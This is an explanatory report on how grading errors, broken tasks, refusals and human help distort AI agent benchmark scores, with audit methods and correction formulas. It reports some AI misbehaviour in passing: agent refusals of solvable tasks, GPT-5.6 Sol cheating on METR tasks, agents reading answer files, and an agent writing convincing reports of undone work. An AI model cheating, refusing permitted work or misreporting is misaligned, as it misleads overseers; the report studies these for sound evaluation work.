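After the review, the institute could no longer say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had refused. The size of the error is unknown because the institute did not report new pass rates with the refusals fixed. Its headline figure was the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, so the refusals would have distorted it most if they recurred on the same tasks.

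The UK AI Security Institute recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks with their scores. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also encourages them to analyse transcripts and share what they find. Summaries of published checks can still leave out important details. For example, the institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short summary of the review, mentions an agent that refused in 10% of its attempts but not the one that refused in 30%.

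Scanning 90 failed transcripts with a model cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, checking one statement across all 6,390 transcripts would probably cost less than about £2,100, because successful transcripts tend to be shorter. The institute only spot-checked the scan results, so the 20–60% range is less certain than the phrase counts.

### Checking the tasks with BenchGuard

A model can check a benchmark for faults before any agent has run. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool that prompts a model to find contradictions among each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings.

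Tu and colleagues' BenchGuard audit found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators later confirmed them. One instruction names a data file that the reference solution doesn't use. Another asks for molecules in a standard text notation, but the grading script looks for drug names, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Several rounds of human review had missed both. Since the audit itself found all 12 defects, they don't show how many others it missed.

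BIXBench is a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. Five models together found 20 of them (83.3%), but the best single model found 13 (54.2%). The audit with all five models cost less than $15.

The models also reported many findings that the experts had not. In one task, all five reported that the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. But most of the extra findings were less useful. Tu and colleagues reviewed 272 of them in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies. Removing duplicates left five groups.

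On ScienceAgentBench, adding the agents' programs and results helped GPT-5.4 find 10 of the 12 confirmed defects instead of 7, and Claude Opus 4.6 find 11 instead of 10. On BIXBench, the effect varied by model. Tu and colleagues leave web, operating-system and interactive tool-use benchmarks to future work, so their results don't show how well BenchGuard would do on a benchmark like τ-bench.

### Faults in the airline tasks

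Reading transcripts can uncover faults that appear only when an agent attempts the task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show this in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, using runs by 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They first looked for two signs that a task may be faulty: a success rate below 5%, and more frequent failure by more capable agents than by less capable ones.

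They then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of failed runs with the airline's policy, the answer key and a written set of questions. If the agent had broken the policy or ignored the customer's main requests, the failure was attributed to the agent. Otherwise, the models had to decide whether the answer key contradicted the policy or the database, or whether the request was ambiguous. Finally, people checked every task.

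Kirgis and colleagues concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicts with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight have ambiguous instructions, and eight have errors in the database, tools or grading. Excluding these tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The excluded tasks are half of the benchmark, so these averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on them (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Broken tasks would be expected to score this low, but Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that agents failed, so removing them was likely to raise the average even if some were merely hard. The documented fault in each task is therefore better evidence that the tasks were broken than the size of the increase.

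Their questions also apply only to failed runs, so this procedure can't find tasks that an agent passes without doing anything. Some such tasks may remain among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues kept.

A second set of questions revealed a weakness that the scores didn't show. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

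### An audit of failed computer-use runs

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs scored as failures by five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. They drew the runs at random from public records, spreading them across agents and, for the desktop benchmark OSWorld, across applications. They practised the labelling on eight other runs.

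GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently read the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every run. They labelled each run a genuine failure, a false failure, a broken task or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Their labels or causes differed in 74 runs.

Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and a random 30 of the 76 on which the models had agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. Where the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled the rest. The 46 runs that no person reviewed kept the models' label.

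| Benchmark | Failures audited | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. False failures made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks 4.7%. Dong and colleagues count a broken task as a wrong verdict even though the agent did fail to complete it, so the 10.7% is the better measure of how often graders reject good work.

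WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's graders rejected valid answers, including a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench ran agents on the live web, where they encountered dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. One broken OSWorld task requires the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery.

The rates for individual benchmarks are very uncertain. WebArena's interval, calculated the same way as the overall one, is about 10% to 42%. WorkArena's true rate could be as high as 14%, even though the audit found no errors there. The 15.3% also reflects this mix of benchmarks, in which OSWorld supplied more than a third of the runs.

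The interval for the overall rate accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement among the labellers. On the 104 runs that all four labelled, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. The five unclear runs add to the uncertainty, since the overall rate would be 18.7% if the verdicts on all of them were wrong.

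The result also depended on screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. The number of false failures GPT-5.5 found fell from 14 to 8, and the number Claude found fell from 10 to 6. An auditor with only text logs would therefore have reported about 40% fewer false failures.

Of the 150 failures, 122 were genuine. The most common cause, in 36 of them, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Dong and colleagues suggest that software could find such runs by looking for repeated actions and unchanged screens, but they haven't tested the idea.

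### Sampling passes as well as failures

This audit covered only runs recorded as failures, so it could not find false successes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how often a score is wrong only for "fail" scores. An audit of failures can only suggest that a benchmark's scores are too low, even if the benchmark has more false successes than false failures.

The ratio of false successes to false failures varies between benchmarks. In METR's study of software repairs, maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests and accepted very few that had failed. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for OSWorld-Verified. Its researchers read every run that the benchmark's scripts had passed and found no false successes. Two people then read the failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and identified 37 and 35 false failures, with 34 in common.

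To measure both false successes and false failures, an auditor should draw separate random samples from the passed and failed runs and weight each sample's error rate by the size of its group. Suppose a benchmark has 300 passes and 700 failures, and the auditor reads 60 of each. If 6 of the sampled passes and 9 of the sampled failures were scored incorrectly, the estimates are 30 false successes (10% of 300) and 105 false failures (15% of 700), for an overall error rate of 13.5%. Pooling the samples without weights would give 15 errors in 120 runs, or 12.5%.

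Random samples can miss rare problems, so it is also worth reading runs that look suspicious. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit a limit or a tool error, successes with unusually few steps, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Errors are probably more common among these runs, so the auditor should leave them out of the estimate or give them less weight.

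An audit that finds no errors is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that people must read about 75 transcripts to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, assuming that they notice 80% of faults. If the fault rate is 5%, the chance of noticing no faults in 75 transcripts is (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^75, or about 5%. A model that notices only half of the faults would have to read about 120. The calculation treats transcripts as independent, so 75 runs of the same few tasks would be much weaker evidence.

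### Checking the auditor

A model that audits transcripts is also a grader and can make the same kinds of mistakes. To validate it, researchers first need a written codebook that defines every label. Mohl and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3 that separates clear faults with no apparent effect on the result (2) from faults that change whether runs pass (3). Without this distinction, an auditor could report a harmless flaw as a scoring error.

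The codebook also needs testing on transcripts that were not used to write it. Mohl and colleagues kept a separate test set and found that their model scanners' performance varied substantially between benchmarks, types of fault and models. The scanners missed some faults but found verified faults in five widely used benchmarks, including faults that people would have struggled to find unaided.

At least two people should then label the test transcripts without seeing the model's labels or each other's. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one reviewer chose and checked 90 transcripts while able to see the automatic labels. For 67 of them, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step. The resulting agreement is weak evidence of how often an independent reader would have agreed with the labels. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could also see the scanners' output on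 the test set.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In the same study, 75 of 81 human labels said that the agent had not genuinely checked its work. A detector that always gave this answer would agree with the reviewer 93% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

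The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A detector that always returns a negative result would score 0, and the study's detector scored 0.29.

Auditors should calculate agreement separately for each kind of judgment, because some are harder than others. In the computer-use audit, the two models agreed on 92.7% of the labels (κ = 0.71) but agreed much less on the causes of genuine failures (κ = 0.41). On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the labels (κ = 0.59), but agreement between a human group and a model was lower (κ = 0.19 to 0.32). These 104 runs include every case where the models disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample.

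Low agreement between people and models is a reason to check cases where the models agree as well as those where they differ. Two models can make the same mistake, which nobody will notice if people review only disagreements. On DMAIC-Bench, three model judges that agreed with one another contradicted the experts in about one case in eight.

An auditor that can see which runs failed may look harder for faults in those runs, and so simply repeat the benchmark's score. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by counting the most serious flags separately for passed and failed runs. On most of the benchmarks compared, the auditor also flagged a substantial number of passed runs, so it was not just repeating the scores.

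People also disagree about what counts as a fault. After checking the 50 airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that a team at Amazon had already reviewed them. The table compares the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty with the lists from Amazon and the two model auditors.

| Auditor | Tasks flagged | Share of flags that Kirgis and colleagues confirmed | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found |
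|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The models found nearly all of the faulty tasks but also flagged many that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. Excluding every task flagged by GPT-5 would leave only 15 of the 50. The models are better used to decide what people should read. Their detection rates may be too high, though, because Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after the models produced a first list.

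The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Of the other nine, five were only on Kirgis and colleagues' list and four were only on Amazon's. Sonnet flagged all 24 tasks on Amazon's list.

Even a fairly simple judgment can be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with human labels, and found 8 false positives. In one, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

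## How scoring errors bias success and reliability figures

Once an audit has estimated how often a grader makes mistakes, an evaluator can work out how much those mistakes changed the published score and sometimes correct it. Grading errors tend to raise weak agents' scores and lower strong agents' scores, and they can distort pass^k much more than pass@1.

### Correcting a success rate

Let p be the true success rate, q the rate that the grader reports, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The reported passes come from two groups. True successes make up a share p of all runs, and the grader passes Se of them. True failures make up the other 1 − p, and the grader wrongly passes 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two groups gives:

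q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

The table applies it to a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Observed success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 52.9% |
| 80% | 88.2% |

The more often an agent fails, the more chances the grader has to pass a failure by mistake, and the fewer it has to fail a success. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is one third here. The grader's errors also shrink every gap between agents by a factor of Se + Sp − 1, or 0.85 here, so the agents with observed rates of 50% and 10% appear 40 points apart when the true gap is 47 points.

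Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showing that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. It overstates every true success rate below 75% and shrinks differences between success rates to 60% of their true size.

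### When the correction fails

The correction fails when a grader's verdicts carry no information. If a grader passes 60% of true successes and also 60% of true failures, then Se + Sp − 1 is zero and the formula divides by zero. The correction can also give an impossible result when the observed rate is outside the range from 1 − Sp to Se, a case that Bristol Vaccine Centre's software documentation warns about. With the grader in the table, an observed rate of 4% would give a corrected rate of −1.2%. Either chance lowered the observed rate, or the error rates are wrong for that agent.

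A small audit is a more common problem. Suppose an auditor finds 20 true successes and 20 true failures, and the grader passed 18 of the successes and failed 19 of the failures. These results give the same sensitivity and specificity as before. But if the grader had passed one more of the failures, the estimated specificity would be 0.90, and the corrected rate for an agent with an observed rate of 10% would fall from 5.9% to zero.

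Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for the audit's uncertainty. For an agent that passes 500 of 1,000 runs, the corrected rate is 52.9%, and the 95% interval with this 40-run audit is about 41% to 67%. A 400-run audit with the same error rates would narrow the interval to about 48% to 58%. Grading more runs automatically would help very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit.

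The auditor must also calculate the right error rates. An audit that samples passes and failures separately, as recommended earlier, measures the share of passes that are false and the share of failures that are false. The correction requires different rates: 1 − Se, the share of true successes that the grader fails, and 1 − Sp, the share of true failures that it passes. In the earlier example, 10% of the benchmark's 300 passes and 15% of its 700 failures were false, so there were 270 + 105 = 375 true successes, a true rate of 37.5%. The grader passed 270 of those 375, so its sensitivity was 0.72. It failed 595 of the 625 true failures, so its specificity was about 0.95. An evaluator who used 0.85 for sensitivity and 0.90 for specificity, taken directly from the audit's 15% and 10%, would lower the observed 30% to 26.7%, moving it further from the true rate.

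The most serious failure occurs when a grader's error rates differ between agents. Suppose two agents both succeed in half of their runs, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for the first agent but 0.80 for the second, which writes more convincing reports of work it has not done. The observed success rates are 47.5% and 55%. If the evaluator corrects both using the first agent's error rates, they become 50% and 58.8%. The correction widens the false gap between the agents from 7.5 to 8.8 points.

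Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the difference each method estimated. A negative number means Gemma's estimated accuracy was lower than Qwen's.

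| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate audits | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's Se + Sp − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion that Qwen was ahead. Separate rates removed the false confidence, but dividing by a number as small as 0.09 made the estimate useless. PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

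These were answers to exam questions, not agent runs. But model graders wrongly accept failed runs at different rates on different tasks, as noted earlier, which suggests that agent benchmarks have the same problem. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before using the same values for all of them, and making a weaker claim if the values differ or the judge is poor.

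Evaluators often have to assume that error rates measured in an audit also apply to cases the audit didn't cover. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. In an audit, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct their estimates and included the audit's uncertainty in their intervals. However, the audit contained no pairs in which people had written both reviews. The researchers assumed that the error rates also apply to those pairs, which they describe as plausible but untested.

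### Random and fixed errors in repeated runs

A grader's average error rate is enough to correct pass@1, but pass^k also depends on whether the errors fall on the same tasks each time. Suppose an agent always succeeds, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of its runs. The errors may be random, with every verdict having a 5% chance of being wrong, or fixed, for instance because 5% of the tasks have a wrong answer key.

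| False failures | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5% of verdicts | 95% | 86% | 66% |
| Fixed, the same 5% of tasks | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If the errors are random, the agent needs eight correct verdicts in a row, which has a probability of 0.95^8, or 66%. A reader would conclude that the agent fails unpredictably on a third of the tasks, although the grader causes all of the inconsistency. If the errors are fixed, the agent seems unable to do a few tasks and perfectly reliable on the others.

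Random false successes inflate pass@k. If an agent always fails and the grader passes 5% of its runs at random, pass@8 is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. If the false passes always fall on the same 5% of tasks, pass@8 is 5%.

The correction formula therefore can't be applied directly to pass^k. With no false successes, the formula divides the observed rate by the sensitivity. Dividing 66.3% by 0.95 gives 69.8%, although the agent's true pass^8 is 100%. The evaluator would have to divide by 0.95 eight times if the errors are random, but only once if they are fixed.

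Grading the same stored runs several times shows how much of the error is random, and taking the majority verdict can reduce that random error. With three gradings per run, random false failures fall from 5% to 0.7%, and pass^8 rises from 66% to 94%. Repetition can't reveal or remove fixed errors, because the grader makes the same mistake every time. Someone has to check the tasks or read the transcripts to find those.

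### The ShellBench results

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. GPT-6 Astra had the highest single-run score, 62.5%. It passed at least one of three runs on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%.

For 90 of the tasks, another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges the agent's work against a list of criteria. The median list has 7.5 criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. The drop from 62.5% to 48.8% could therefore come from an inconsistent agent, an inconsistent judge, or both.

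The published rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose Astra were perfectly consistent, always solving the same 63.4% of tasks and never solving the rest. Suppose also that the judge randomly marked 8.4% of successful runs as failures and 12.1% of failed runs as successes. The expected rates would then be 62.5% for one run, 75.1% for at least one success in three runs and 48.8% for success in all three, the same as the published rates. A perfect judge and a less consistent agent could produce the same figures.

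Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and 6 received both a pass and a fail. Errors as frequent as those in the invented example would give about 7 of 40 submissions both grades if the judge graded each one twice, and more if it graded them more often. The judge's randomness could explain a substantial part of the drop, although 40 submissions are too few to say how much.

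They also compared the judge with people who had not seen its verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%), each about a single criterion. Koc and colleagues say the comparison does not establish how accurately the judge grades whole tasks. If the judge had an independent 10.1% chance of error on each of eight criteria, it would get all eight right only 43% of the time. Not every mistake would change the overall grade, since one real failure is enough to fail the task. Errors may also cluster in the same submissions. Whole-task accuracy could therefore be well above 43%, but it can't be calculated from the 89.9% agreement rate alone.

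The researchers chose the sample partly by verdict, so 89.9% is also not an estimate of the judge's agreement with people across all of the benchmark's criteria. People confirmed 94% of the judge's passes but only 80% of its fails. On safety criteria, such as not revealing private information, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails. Across the benchmark, 94% of verdicts on safety criteria are passes, and weighting the sample's passes and fails to match raises agreement on these criteria from 90% to about 94%, though this estimate relies on only 17 fails.

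The comparison also gives a single agreement rate for all the models. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was one of the models tested and finished 1.1 points behind Astra. If it graded its own work slightly more leniently than Astra's, the true gap would be larger, and correcting both scores with the same error rates would not remove that bias.

Finally, agreement on the criteria doesn't show that they measure what a reader cares about. Caban makes the general point that raters can agree perfectly while measuring the wrong thing. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 152 (29%) passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required source files. The user had asked for those files, so these runs were correctly failed by the benchmark's standard. But the 98% figure is more useful to someone who only wants a suitable restaurant.

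Such a rule can affect harnesses differently. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine runs in the Codex harness failed the restaurant task only because of the source-naming criterion, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues rescored the same submissions without the criteria on naming sources and rejecting outdated information. Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and the score of the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. Codex moved from fourth among the harnesses to first, though the top four were within 0.2 points of one another before the rescoring and within 1.5 points after it.

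### Reliability measures beyond pass^k

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on τ-bench and GAIA. Its measures include consistency between runs, safety (whether the agent respects constraints) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results). The researchers report that safety and predictability improved "almost universally" when they evaluated the agents on a subset of tasks they had checked and cleared of grading errors. The page doesn't give the size of the improvement.

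Grading errors probably lower predictability scores. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the grader marks the answer wrong. A wrong answer key can also make a permitted action look like a violation. The researchers don't mention a similar improvement in consistency. This fits with errors that repeat on every run, because a task that the grader always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

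Random errors do lower consistency, by an amount that depends on the formula. The tracker now calculates consistency for each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that passed, so a task that passes in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The original formula contained a statistical mistake that gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. In the earlier example of an agent that always succeeds and a grader that randomly fails 5% of its runs, the expected consistency with five runs per task is about 0.85 under the corrected formula and 0.77 under the original, although the agent's true consistency is 1.

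The Princeton researchers also found errors in their GAIA harness, some of which raised scores and some of which lowered them. The agent could open a file that contained the correct answers, and it sometimes visited websites that had copies of them. Passes obtained this way are false successes if the benchmark is meant to test research and reasoning. Tasks with an Excel file were broken because the harness lacked a software component, so the agent failed all of them. The researchers fixed all of these problems, so any later change in a GAIA score combines the downward effect of removing false successes with the upward effect of repairing the Excel tasks.

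### Time horizons

A time horizon summarises success on tasks of different lengths. A 50% horizon of four hours means the agent is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It doesn't mean the agent runs for four hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

Human help can raise an agent's time horizon far more than its average success rate, because people have more chances to step in during long tasks. In this invented example, an agent attempts equal numbers of one-hour and eight-hour tasks, and people help only with the eight-hour ones.

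| Task length | Success without help | Success with or without help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70% | 70% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 50% |

Counting assisted successes raises the average success rate from 50% to 60%. It also raises the 50% horizon from 2.8 hours to 8 hours, if a logistic curve relates success to the logarithm of task length. If human help had instead raised success on the one-hour tasks from 70% to 90%, the average would also be 60%, but the horizon would be 4.5 hours. Failures wrongly scored as successes on long tasks have the same effect as human help on those tasks.

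In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. R&D World reports that METR's estimate depended on how it treated the runs with detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
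| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and runs. METR usually counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating runs as successes would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6.

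Counting cheating runs as failures is right if the question is which tasks the model completes within the rules. But as evidence of ability, a cheating run is like a refusal, because neither shows whether an honest attempt would have worked. Discarding cheating runs has the same weakness as discarding refusals. It also removed data from some of the most informative tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

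METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detected cheating, because any cheating run it missed would count as a success and raise the estimate.

### One ledger of 200 runs

Grading errors, refusals, broken tasks and human help can all affect the same headline figure. The table below sorts 200 invented runs into categories that don't overlap. An empty run is one in which the agent did nothing and still passed.

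| Grader's verdict | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The agent did the task alone | 76 |
| Pass | The agent did the task after a person helped | 30 |
| Pass | Empty run | 4 |
| Fail | False failure: the agent did the task alone | 6 |
| Fail | Refusal of a task that the agent should have done | 20 |
| Fail | Broken task | 10 |
| Fail | Ordinary failure | 54 |

The grader passed 110 runs, so the headline success rate is 55%. An evaluator finds the number of verified unassisted successes by removing the 30 assisted passes and the 4 empty runs, then adding the 6 false failures, which gives 82. The reporting table shows how the result depends on the question being asked.

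| Question | Successes counted | Runs counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often did the grader record a pass? | 110 | 200 | 55.0% |
| How often did the user get a finished task, with or without help? | 82 + 30 = 112 | 200 | 56.0% |
| How often did the agent finish the task alone? | 82 | 200 | 41.0% |
| How often did it finish alone when the task was possible? | 82 | 190 | 43.2% |
| What would that rate be if every refused run had succeeded alone? | 82 + 20 = 102 | 190 | 53.7% |
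| What would it be if assisted successes counted too? | 102 + 30 = 132 | 190 | 69.5% |

The 41% is the success rate a user would have had without help only if all 30 assisted runs would otherwise have failed. As in the earlier example of 100 supervised runs, some of them might have succeeded anyway. If all 30 would have succeeded without help, the rate would be 56%.

The 43.2% figure is better for comparing agents, provided the evaluator excludes the same broken tasks for all of them. It is the lower end of the range for refusals described earlier, and 53.7% is the upper end. A safety evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating a model should also consider the 69.5% figure. This is the agent's success rate if every refused run and every assisted success would have succeeded without help, and every ordinary failure would still have failed.

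The correction formula can't replace the ledger, because it corrects only the grader's mistakes, and passing an assisted success isn't a mistake for a grader that checks only the result. The grader passed 106 of the 112 true successes, assisted or not, for a sensitivity of 94.6%. It failed 84 of the 88 other runs, for a specificity of 95.5%. Applying the formula to the headline figure of 55% gives 56%, the share of tasks finished with or without help.

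The choice of figure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent passes 100 of 200 runs on the same tasks, all without help, and the grader scores every run correctly. The second agent trails the first by 5 points on the headline figure but leads by 9 points on unassisted success.

Some runs fit more than one category, for example when a person helps with a task that turns out to be broken. The evaluator needs to decide beforehand which category takes priority, or the counts won't add up to 200. This ledger also counts failed assisted runs as ordinary failures. A report should give their number separately, because readers need it to work out the possible range of unassisted success.

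The reporting table is easier to check if the evaluator publishes several other details with it:

- **The grader's error rates.** Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, the size of the audit, and whether the same rates apply to every model. A report should also state whether the published score is corrected.
- **Agreement between raters.** Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa.
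- **Results of grading the same runs again.** Without these, readers can't tell how much of a low pass^k comes from the grader.
- **The cause of each failure, with the evidence.** Dong and colleagues recommend releasing screenshots, tool inputs and outputs, and timestamps, along with the evaluation date and the hardware.

Sampling error remains even if every label is right. If the 200 runs are independent, the 95% interval for the 41% is about 34% to 48%. If the runs repeat a few tasks, performance on new tasks is more uncertain.
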